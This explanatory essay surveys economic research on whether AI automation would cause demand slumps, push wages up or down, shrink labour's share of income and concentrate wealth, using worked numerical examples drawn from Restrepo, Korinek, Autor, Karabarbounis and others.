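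The loop leaves out what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. Citrini Research gives the example of a company that used to spend 100 million dollars a year on employees and 5 million on AI, and now spends 70 million and 20 million. Employees have lost 30 million. AI suppliers have gained 15 million, and the other 15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Citrini calls output that never circulates through the economy "Ghost GDP", but every dollar of output is somebody's income, so total spending falls only if the people who gain the money spend and invest less of it than the employees would have.

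That could happen, because wealthy shareholders save more of an extra dollar than most workers do. Suppose the employees would have spent 90 per cent of the 30 million dollars, and the people who now receive it spend or invest 60 per cent. Spending then falls by 9 million dollars, less than a third of the lost wages. If the recipients invested all the rest, for example in data centres, spending would not fall. Allen's account of industrial Britain relies on this kind of investment, and so does the extreme scenario, in which the capital stock is 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. But some of the spending would leave the United States, because many of the chips come from Taiwan and Korea.

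If owners want to save more than firms want to invest, the central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, and the government can send people money. Citrini Research replies that cheap credit cannot change the fact that an AI agent does a product manager's work for $200 a month. Citrini is right about that, but it confuses the loss of a particular job with a shortage of spending. Lower rates can prevent a slump without bringing back the product manager's job, as long as they lead people to buy enough of something else.

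The more serious difficulty is that government help may come too late. Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, and Congress may argue for months while borrowers default. The US government also relies heavily on taxes on wages, so its revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. In the scenario, tax receipts are 12 per cent below forecast. Because the government borrows in its own currency, it could still spend, as it did on a huge scale during the pandemic, but Congress would have to approve the spending.

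Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities quickly published a rebuttal based on current economic data, according to Fortune (2026). Such data can show that the loop had not begun, which Citrini Research accepted, but they cannot rule out that it will begin later. A recession caused by rapid layoffs is possible. The claim that such a recession would have "no natural brake" is much weaker, because it holds only if owners neither spend nor invest their gains and governments keep failing to respond.

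Supporting demand would still not restore what people used to earn from their skills. In Citrini's story, a product manager earning $180,000 a year loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Good policy could sustain demand for rides, but driving would still pay less than her old job.

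## Would people still earn wages if AI could do every job?

Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, people still do most of the economy's work. If AI could do all of it, people could still earn wages, because running machines costs money too. Most economists who have modelled this case expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero, but they disagree about whether wages themselves would rise, stay flat or collapse.

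### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo works out what happens to wages in the long run if an economy develops AGI. He assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace an hour of human labour. For physical work, he counts the energy and machinery that the AI controls as part of that compute. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit. By his figures, the world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ today.

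Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if keeping the amount of it fixed would eventually stop economic growth or make its value rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising indefinitely. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

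His argument then has four steps:

1. **Compute takes over all bottleneck work.** If only people could maintain power stations, the number of people would limit how much maintenance got done. As the rest of the economy grew, their pay would rise until compute became the cheaper option. People may go on doing some of this work alongside AI.
2. **Compute and labour add up instead of multiplying.** Before AGI, computers make workers more productive, because each needs the other. Afterwards, a worker's contribution is the compute that she frees for other uses.
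3. **The cost of replacing a worker caps her wage.** In bottleneck work she earns exactly the value of the compute that would replace her. In supplementary work that AI leaves to people she earns less, since at a higher wage compute would take over.
4. **The labour share tends to zero.** The value of all human work has a ceiling, while output does not.

If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

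output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

where A is the output that one unit of compute produces.

Imagine an economy with 100 workers and 100 units of compute. One unit can replace one worker and produces $50,000 of output a year. No employer will pay a worker more than $50,000, because compute does the same work for that price, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below it. The economy then adds compute until output has grown a hundredfold:

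| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 |
| Units of compute | 100 | 19,900 |
| Total output | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Wage | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Labour share | 50% | 0.5% |

In the model, the wage does not fall as compute becomes plentiful, because nothing else is scarce and each additional unit of compute is as useful as the first. Better algorithms don't necessarily lower the wage either. If engineers halve the compute needed for every task, a worker frees up half as much compute as before, but each unit produces twice as much, so the wage stays the same. If they halve it only for translation, translators' pay falls by almost half, unless they can move to work that is harder to replace.

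An economy like the one in the right-hand column needs far more compute than exists today. In a revised version of their 2023 survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it would take eight years for the number of virtual researchers to match the number of people alive today. Restrepo's estimates of the brain's computing power are 10 to 1,000 times higher than the one behind this calculation, and using them would add roughly three to eight years.

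The pace may not last. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Specialised AI chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If chips and algorithms stop improving, doubling the compute would double its cost. AI that could do a job might then cost more than a human worker for a long time.

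### Comparative advantage

Some economists respond to fears about wages with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper from the Knight Institute, argues that even if machines are better at every task, it is more efficient to leave people the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. This is a good reason to expect people would have something to do, but it does not show what they would be paid.

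Suppose an AI running on one unit of compute can review 100 contracts or hold 20 therapy sessions in an hour, while a person can review one contract or hold one session. Each therapy session means five fewer contracts reviewed if the AI holds it but only one fewer if the person does, so the person has a comparative advantage in therapy. If the compute costs $10 an hour to rent, an AI session costs 50 cents. If there is enough compute for AI to provide some of the therapy too, a human therapist offering the same service can charge no more than 50 cents an hour.

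She still gains from trade. An hour of therapy earns her 50 cents, which buys five contract reviews now that each costs 10 cents, and she could have done only one herself in that hour. But her comparative advantage does not raise her wage. If the stock of compute grows a hundredfold, she will still earn 50 cents an hour in a far larger economy.

Restrepo points out that when one country in Ricardo's example is much larger than the other, the large country makes both products, and its costs set their relative price. The example is often taught as though each country must specialise in one product. In an economy with AGI, compute corresponds to the large country.

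### Would the wage cover the cost of living?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group could not end up poorer than they were before there was any compute. If 1 per cent of them moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce what they would have produced in the old economy. A competitive economy already arranges work to maximize output, so the move cannot raise total output. So these workers must already produce and earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

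The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, and Thompson and colleagues make it one of their main objections. They add that some scarce inputs, such as rare earth minerals, may limit growth however capable AI becomes.

The model does not tie wages to what a person needs to live. If a machine that can replace a worker costs $2,000 a year to own and run, her employer will pay her no more than that, even if her food and rent come to $10,000. Cheap machines would also lower the price of many things she buys, so the greatest danger is the price of goods that machines cannot make more of, above all land.

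*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives formulas that show how much wages could fall and land rents could rise. Suppose land and other natural resources receive 5 per cent of income, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and technology does not change. If the combined number of workers and machines grows a hundredfold, a day's wage buys about 21 per cent fewer goods. The rent on land rises to about 79 times its earlier level, so a day's wage rents a hundredth as much land as before.

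Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy too, for example by making more of both usable. He adds that even if it did not, combined income from wages and land would rise, and people own the land. This would not help tenants, who do not receive the income from land.

Physical shortages are probably distant. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, with no clear upward trend, and that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. But rents can rise long before anything runs out. People would need income besides wages if rents rose faster than machines cut the cost of everything else.

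### Wages that rise and then collapse

Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all. Workers today already use machines, and their work is valuable partly because machines cannot do it. Full automation could therefore leave them poorer than they are now, and Thompson and colleagues consider gains for workers "much less assured" than Restrepo suggests.

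Korinek and Suh's model shows how that could happen. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them, and the most demanding task that machines can manage gets harder every year. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Automation at first raises the wage, because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks and cheap machines do the rest. Labour stays scarce as long as

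capital ÷ share of tasks that machines can do > labour ÷ share of tasks that only people can do

Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker. With that much capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks. The other 18 per cent would not provide enough work for everyone, so some people would have to compete with machines for the tasks machines can do. Because all workers in the basic model are alike, everyone's pay would then fall to what a machine earns. Building more capital postpones this point, so the wage depends on whether investment keeps up with automation.

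They simulate four cases:

| Case | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Keep rising |
| AGI in 20 years | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly at first, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

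Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 in the model's units. Under full automation, the wage falls by almost two thirds to 0.5, the same as workers would earn in the model if machines could do nothing. Restrepo's guarantee that wages won't fall below that level therefore holds, but it gives little protection to people earning today's wage.

Restrepo expects sudden wage losses if progress in algorithms, not a shortage of compute, determines when AI takes over each task. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn a premium, which disappears when AI learns the last of those tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this premium with pay in the building trades today, where workers on data centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other sites. If compute is the limit, firms automate tasks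 gradually, as it becomes worthwhile, and in Restrepo's model total wages rise throughout.

The collapse in wages need not be permanent. In the two AGI cases, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while the wage stays flat, because Korinek and Suh hold general technology constant. When they also let AI automate research, better technology makes people and machines more productive and the wage starts to grow again. Scarce resources have the opposite effect. If a tenth of income goes to natural resources, wages peak after about ten years even at the business-as-usual pace of automation, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

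A government could keep wages rising by holding back automation. Korinek and Suh find that this reduces output only slightly at first, but output eventually becomes a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

New tasks have replaced much of the work that earlier machines took over, but they would protect workers less if AI could do every job. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine abilities people already had. To write prompts for an AI, for example, a person must decide what they want, write it down, read the answer and judge whether to try again. A machine with all of these abilities could do any such job as soon as it existed.

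### Hard tasks that keep labour scarce

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect the last tasks to take much longer to automate. They treat tasks as even stronger complements, with an elasticity of 0.3, so the tasks that machines do badly (the "weak links") limit what the whole economy can produce.

To show how strong this limit is, they suppose that machines become infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a third of GDP, roughly all cognitive labour. GDP rises by the factor

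(1 ÷ (1 − share))^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

With a share of one third and an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5 it rises by half, and with 0.75 it more than triples. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which is uncertain.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation also speeds up research. What happens to labour depends on how many tasks machines eventually take over:

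- If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, labour's share of income eventually rises to 100 per cent. The automated tasks become so cheap that almost all spending goes to the people who do the rest. Growth slows to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve at their work.
- If the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share stays near 37 per cent.
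- If machines take over every task by some date, capital's share rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes.

Jones and Tonetti agree with Restrepo about the outcome of full automation. They reach the opposite result for labour only if machines remain unable to do some essential task, which Restrepo's first assumption rules out. Their examples of work that people may keep for at least several decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. These jobs are hard to automate now, but machines with enough compute might eventually do them.

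Economic data may not show in time which of the three paths the economy is on. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and the three paths look almost the same for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and the path with full automation diverges from the others within a few decades.

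Both simulations rest on an estimate of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". In the private business sector as a whole, they find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

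In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects to assuming that many tasks will long resist AI because they resisted the machines of the past century. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more general-purpose than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The objection is reasonable, because automating one task with earlier machines did little to automate the next, whereas a single AI system might learn many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. If it did, the weak links would disappear together, and so would the wages that depended on them.

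### What decides whether wages rise or fall

Trammell and Korinek's survey, which the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026, compares many such models. Their results depend mainly on how closely machines can substitute for people and whether natural resources are scarce. The table assumes that machines can drive growth without people and that technical progress goes into improving machines:

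| Machines as substitutes for people | Natural resources | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect | Plentiful | Falls to zero | Rise quickly |
| Perfect | Plentiful | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Close but imperfect | Scarce | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Perfect | Scarce | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the existing workers gain as a group, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose. People can therefore benefit from machines without being better than them, but only if they differ from the machines in some way that buyers value.

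Wages can rise even if machines are close substitutes for people. When natural resources are scarce, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people stays below a certain limit. If natural resources receive 5 per cent of income, that limit is 20, far above any ordinary estimate. Land rents would still rise faster than wages, so workers could afford less and less land even as their pay grew.

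Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, because robots compete with workers for capital. A haulage firm will buy a lorry for a human driver only if the lorry earns as much as the same money invested in robots. As robots improve, investors demand a higher return, and firms give each worker less equipment. In Trammell and Korinek's example, equipment receives a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, and wages rise only if workers' own productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots'. Caselli and Manning avoid this problem in their more hopeful result by assuming that capital owners do not need a higher return.

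### Would people still pay for people?

One way to remain different from machines is to be human. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that "humans want humans". His article *AI and the Human Condition* responds to an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expect capital to replace labour almost entirely. Thompson points out that nobody could have imagined being a professional podcaster a few decades ago, and he believes listeners want a real person, mistakes included. He also expects people to keep preferring human lovers, and to impress them with human-made things.

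In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to a "relational sector", where part of a service's value comes from the human who provides it. As people grow richer and machines meet their basic needs cheaply, workers would move into this sector as they once moved from farms into factories and offices. Thompson and colleagues also note that richer people spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment, a shift that Restrepo's model leaves out.

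If Imas is right, wages could grow with the economy. Suppose that people in the earlier example, with 100 workers and an output of $1 billion, spend a tenth of their income on services they will accept only from other people. The workers would share $100 million, or $1 million each, instead of earning $50,000 each. Labour's share of income would stay at 10 per cent however much compute the economy added.

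Restrepo doubts that people would insist on human workers whatever the price. In this example, the $1 million that pays for one person would buy 20 units of compute, the equivalent of 20 AI workers, and he argues that "quantity has a quality all its own". He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical AI because it lacked the human touch.

His reply is convincing when the client mainly wants a result, such as a correct diagnosis. It is less convincing when people want a human to provide the service. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators care about human effort and achievement. A machine that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not replace the sprinters.

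There is evidence that buyers care who made something. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* describes a painting that sold for $2 million as a Picasso and turned out to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual copy. However, this example shows the value of work by one famous person rather than of human labour in general. A summary of Imas's essay *What Will Be Scarce?* describes a more relevant experiment, which it attributes to Imas and Mandel. Making a work of art exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent when a human had made it, but by only 21 per cent when AI had.

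According to the same summary, Starbucks concluded that cutting baristas had been a mistake, because customers valued hospitality and small details such as handwritten notes. Thompson adds that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, had fallen to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind more than ten social apps built around people. In both cases people were competing with the machines of the mid-2020s, so neither case can show what customers would choose if AI were warmer, more attentive and much cheaper.

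Even a lasting preference for human workers may not support many good jobs. One podcaster can entertain millions, so strong demand for human hosts could make a few of them rich but create few other jobs. Care is more promising, because a carer can keep only a few people company at a time. But if millions of displaced workers became carers, they would compete with one another as the handloom weavers did, and their pay would depend on how much clients' spending on care grew. Thompson suggests that cheaper labour might let societies build beautiful things again, as they did with cathedrals. That would give people work, but it depends on low wages.

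Some jobs might remain human because society decides that they should. *What will remain for people to do* argues that certain tasks may need a person to exercise moral judgement. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of it, labour could stay scarce and wages keep rising even after machines could do everything. But Korinek and Suh also suggest that machines could take these jobs. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it might become hard to defend leaving cases to people. And a robot priest might imitate a human so well, down to deliberate imperfections, that the congregation could not tell the difference.

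## Who has received the gains from automation so far?

If full automation pushed workers' share of income towards zero, it would continue a decline that began decades ago. That share has fallen by roughly six percentage points worldwide since about 1980. Average wages in rich countries rose over the same period, so workers received some of the gains from new technology, but owners of capital received a growing part.

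Gains can also go mainly to some workers at the expense of others, or to a few firms that pull ahead of their competitors. One kind of concentration can grow while another shrinks. For example, a law firm that replaces its best-paid associates with software narrows the pay gap between its lawyers and receptionists, but moves income from wages to the partners who own the firm. If every rival buys the same software, no firm gains an advantage over the others.

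### How far the labour share has fallen

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) used national accounts from 59 countries and found that labour's share of the income generated by companies had fallen by 5 percentage points in 35 years. The share trended downward in 42 of the countries.

*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023), a later review, puts the fall in labor's share of income for whole economies at about 6 percentage points since 1980. The share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including China, India, Germany and Japan, and rose in Britain, Brazil and Russia. In the United States it barely changed between 1946 and 1970, then fell by 1.6 to 1.8 points a decade. The share fell within 16 of 20 American industries, so a shift from factories to services cannot explain the decline. In manufacturing it fell by almost 12 points.

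The official American figure has fallen further, from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

### Disputes over measurement

Part of the difference comes from how statisticians treat the self-employed. An Uber driver's takings pay partly for her time and partly for the use of her car, and nobody records the split. One method assumes that she earns the same hourly wage as an employee. Another assumes that her takings divide between labour and capital as income does in the rest of the economy. A third avoids the problem by counting only corporations. Karabarbounis compares the results for the United States:

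| Measure of the labour share | Change in trend, 1946–2022 |
|---|---|
| Self-employed earn an employee's wage | −9.3 points |
| Self-employed income splits as elsewhere | −6.5 points |
| The same, without housing | −4.5 points |
| Corporations only | −7.2 points |

The official series uses roughly the first method, which shows the largest fall. It also excludes farms, government and owner-occupied housing, so its 52.7 per cent is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

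Almost all income from housing counts as capital income, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Statisticians have to estimate that rent, and much of it goes to households that live mainly on wages. Excluding housing makes the fall in labour's share of income smaller, so some of the share that labour lost went to property owners and had little to do with machines in workplaces.

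The third dispute is about depreciation, the cost of replacing capital as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Suppose a firm earns 100, pays its workers 60 and spends 10 on replacing old machinery. Labour's share is 60 per cent of gross income, but 67 per cent of income after depreciation. If the firm switches to software that needs replacing sooner, it might pay workers 57 and spend 15 on replacements. The gross share falls by three percentage points, while the net share stays at 67 per cent. Karabarbounis prefers the gross measure because replacing capital uses real resources and because depreciation is itself an estimate. There is also a good case for using the net measure to judge how much owners can spend.

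These choices change the size of the decline a great deal, but all of Karabarbounis's measures fall after 1946.

### Why the share fell

The labour share has fallen in countries as different as India, Korea and France, which counts against purely national causes. Weaker unions probably mattered in some places. In Germany, the labour share fell faster after reforms in the 2000s reduced workers' bargaining power. But Karabarbounis points out that it also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers most employees. Trade also fits the pattern poorly. If rich countries had simply moved labour-intensive work to poorer ones, labour's share should have risen in China, India and Mexico, but it did not.

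Cheaper capital goods are a more general cause. The price of investment goods, such as computers and machinery, fell by about 25 per cent relative to consumer goods after 1975. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries with larger and smaller price falls and estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25. At that value, a 25 per cent price fall multiplies capital's share of income by

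0.75^(1 − 1.25) ≈ 1.07

If capital started with 35 per cent of income, it would end with nearly 38 per cent. Labour's share would fall by about two and a half points, half of the observed decline.

This explanation works only if the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, as most earlier studies found, cheaper capital would have raised the labour share. Karabarbounis replies that studies of individual firms miss part of the substitution. Even if no firm can replace its workers, customers can move to a rival that uses more machines, and the economy then replaces labour with capital.

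In 2020, David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues made shifts in market share between firms central to their explanation of the falling labour share. Very productive "superstar" firms tend to spend less of their income on wages, and they have taken a growing part of the market. If firms that spend 70 per cent of their income on wages lose a fifth of the market to firms that spend 40 per cent, the overall labour share falls by six percentage points, even if every firm spends the same share on wages as before.

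Large firms may have grown because they were better, or because they faced too little competition. A firm with market power can raise its prices further above its costs, which leaves a smaller part of its revenue for wages. One well-known estimate is that American markups rose from about 20 to 60 per cent over forty years. Karabarbounis believes that markups rose, but finds so large an increase implausible. He and Neiman estimated a global rise of about 6 percentage points, enough to account for roughly the other half of the decline in labour's share.

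Automation lowers the labour share whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but its contribution to the decline is hard to isolate. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates are not independent proof of that contribution, because they rely partly on falling labour shares. Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible cause is technology, through automation, cheaper capital and the growth of large firms, but acknowledges that economists have reached no consensus. The breadth of the decline supports a technological cause, but does not show how much of the decline was due to machines replacing people.

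How worrying the decline is depends heavily on its cause. Karabarbounis and Neiman simulated two economies in which the labour share fell by the same amount. The average household became much better off when cheaper capital goods caused the fall, but slightly worse off when higher markups did. Their model ignores differences between households, so many could lose even in the better case.

### Can a falling share raise wages?

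Wages can rise while the labour share falls if output per worker grows fast enough. In Yango's model, AI raises wages and lowers the labour share for every elasticity in the range the evidence supports.

A working paper from MIT's Shaping the Future of Work initiative makes a stronger claim, that the falling share itself raised American wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, multiply the labour share by output per worker, which in their model also depends on the share. In the simplest version,

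average wage = labour share × A × k^(1 − labour share)

where k is the capital available for each hour of work and A is total factor productivity. When capital takes over more of the production, the first term falls. But if capital is plentiful, the last term rises, because the economy makes more use of the input it has in abundance. Some labour share in between gives the highest wage, and it depends only on k.

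Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share was above that level in the United States and in 11 other industrialised countries. In the American data, each 1 per cent fall in the share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent, is associated with a wage 2.4 per cent higher than it would otherwise be. The share fell by an average of 0.1 per cent a year between 1954 and 2019, which would have added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual wage growth. This gives the paper's headline figure, that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth over the period. Better technology and more capital per hour account for most of the rest. In the other countries, taken together, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and Autor and Kausik calculate that this held wages back.

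The estimate assumes that firms compete, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that the labour share fell because of new products, new processes or more capital. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if market power caused the fall, it would have lowered wages directly with no offsetting gain. If markups explain close to half of the American decline, as Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate for the world, the 16 per cent figure would be too high.

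The model also holds total factor productivity fixed while the labour share changes, which makes its answer depend on the units of measurement. With capital of 150 dollars per hour, the simple equation gives the highest wage at a labour share of about 20 per cent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, as 0.15, wages in the equation rise until the labour share reaches 100 per cent. The fuller equation that Autor and Kausik fit to the data has the same weakness, so the 16 per cent figure depends on the choice of units. This does not affect their general point that a lower labour share can accompany higher wages and even help to cause them.

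Autor and Kausik also accept that a lower labour share can reduce wages in some sectors and raise inequality, since few people own much capital.

### What AI has added to profits and wages

In 2022, American workers' share of income was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, so AI cannot have caused most of the decline, though it may be contributing now. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay by 0.7 per cent. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter alone. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible reason for the strong productivity growth, alongside other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. Quarterly figures are erratic, however. Real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1 per cent in the second quarter and rose at an annual rate of 1 per cent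 in the third.

National totals combine the effects of AI with those of everything else, so Makridis and Johnston, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, compared industries state by state. They used records that cover more than 95 per cent of American employers from 2017 to 2024. An industry employs a different mix of occupations in Texas than in Oklahoma, so its exposure to AI differs between them. The researchers measured that mix before the pandemic and then tracked output, employment and pay.

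By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had about 10 per cent more output, 3.9 per cent more employment and a total wage bill 4.8 per cent higher. Wages started at about 60 per cent of output, so labour's part of each extra dollar was

0.60 × 4.8 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.29

or 29 cents, about half of what it would have been at the old labour share. The article states that the labour share therefore fell by five percentage points. Its own numbers imply a fall of 5 per cent, from 60 to about 57, which is closer to three points.

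Makridis and Johnston describe the other 71 cents as profits. Some of it must also pay for computers, buildings and other capital, so owners did not keep all of it. The split also depends on the output estimate. The abstract of their working paper, *AI, Output, and Employment* (2026), puts the rise in output at 7 per cent. If the wage bill still rose by 4.8 per cent, labour would have received about 41 cents of each extra dollar.

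The gains also depended on whether AI could work independently. Employment rose by about 4 per cent where AI needed human collaboration, but where it could work independently, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly, as the task model would predict.

A harder problem is that the effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier business tools, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers. But 2021 was also a boom year for much of the office work that AI can affect, which could explain the effects instead. They adjust for national trends in each industry and overall trends in each state, which rules out the simplest version of this objection. The boom may still have been strongest in the states where an industry already employed the most programmers and analysts.

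### Narrower pay gaps and wider wealth gaps

AI might narrow the pay gaps that earlier automation widened, because it can do more of the work that well-paid people do. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), finds that about 60 per cent of British workers near the top of the income distribution are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with about 15 per cent near the bottom.

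They put this pattern into a task model and assumed that AI would raise the capital share by 5.5 points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same to 100 if one person has everything:

| | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
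| AI, if it also helps well-paid workers | −0.22 | +7.16 |
| AI, if firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 |

Wages become more equal and wealth less equal because highly paid people also own most of the shares. For example, a lawyer might earn £150,000 and own £1 million of shares that return 5 per cent a year, while a carer earns £25,000 and owns no shares. If AI cuts the lawyer's pay by 10 per cent, raises the carer's by 4 per cent and lifts the return on shares to 7 per cent, the lawyer's pay falls from six times the carer's to about five times. But her total income rises from £200,000 to £205,000, because her investments bring in another £20,000. She can save more than before, so the gap in wealth grows.

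Both effects are largest when firms choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive workers saves the most money. In that version of the model, output rises by 20.7 per cent and the average wage falls by half a per cent, so the owners of capital receive almost all of the gain.

Rockall and colleagues assume that nobody becomes unemployed or changes occupation, that only a tenth of households can invest in business capital, and that returns rise because savers do not supply enough new capital to hold them down. Much of the rise in wealth inequality comes from the second and third assumptions. A young lawyer with debts and no shares would take the pay cut without receiving the higher returns.

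Pay has not yet followed the IMF model's main forecast. Makridis and Johnston find that by 2023–2024, greater exposure to AI had raised hourly wages by 1.4 per cent for graduates and by about 0.5 per cent for other workers, which slightly widened the pay gap between the two groups. Those figures cover only people with jobs, so they leave out graduates whom employers did not hire. The wage figures fit better with the version of the model in which AI helps well-paid workers than with the version in which it only replaces them.

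### Which firms keep the gains

Evidence on concentration among firms is strongest for the decades before generative AI. Business shifted towards large firms with low labour shares, and a small group at the top accounted for most of the measured rise in markups. Makridis and Johnston cannot tell whether AI has continued these trends, because they use industry totals. They report that new firms are entering industries exposed to AI and creating jobs there, which would tend to reduce concentration. They also cite research showing that firms in the same industry get very different results from AI, largely depending on whether managers encourage its use.

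Makridis and Johnston leave open whether owners will keep such a large share of the gains. Early adopters can earn unusually high profits while their rivals still have higher costs. Once the rivals buy similar tools, competition should lower prices and pass some of those profits to customers, including workers. Profits would last longer if an early lead gave a firm something its rivals could not buy, such as exclusive data or a dominant market position.

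## Would full automation concentrate wealth without limit?

Capital's dependence on workers has limited how far rich families can pull ahead of everyone else. When there is more capital than workers can use, it becomes less valuable, so the return on large fortunes falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, that full automation would remove this limit, and that wealth could then keep concentrating indefinitely.

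The essay takes up a claim that the economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013, that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about an automated future. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rich people's capital grows faster than other people's, because they save more of their income and earn higher returns.
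2. While production needs workers, adding capital lowers its return and raises wages.
3. Once machines can fully replace workers, adding capital no longer does either.
4. Nothing else breaks up large fortunes quickly enough.

### How accumulation has limited itself

A third hammer adds little to what a person with two hands can do. How quickly extra capital loses its value depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Take an economy with an income of 100, of which capital receives 40 and workers 60. Its capital then doubles, while technology and the number of workers stay the same:

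| Elasticity | Income from capital | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31 | 94 | 25% |
| 2 | 66 | 70 | 49% |
| Perfect substitutes | 80 | 60 | 57% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have twice as much capital but less income than before, and workers receive the whole gain. With perfect substitutes, the return on each machine stays the same, so the owners' income doubles and wages do not change.

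Piketty believed that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour had been above one for centuries. Trammell and Patel disagree, citing a review that covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 is one of the exceptions. If it is right, the limit on accumulation had disappeared before AI arrived.

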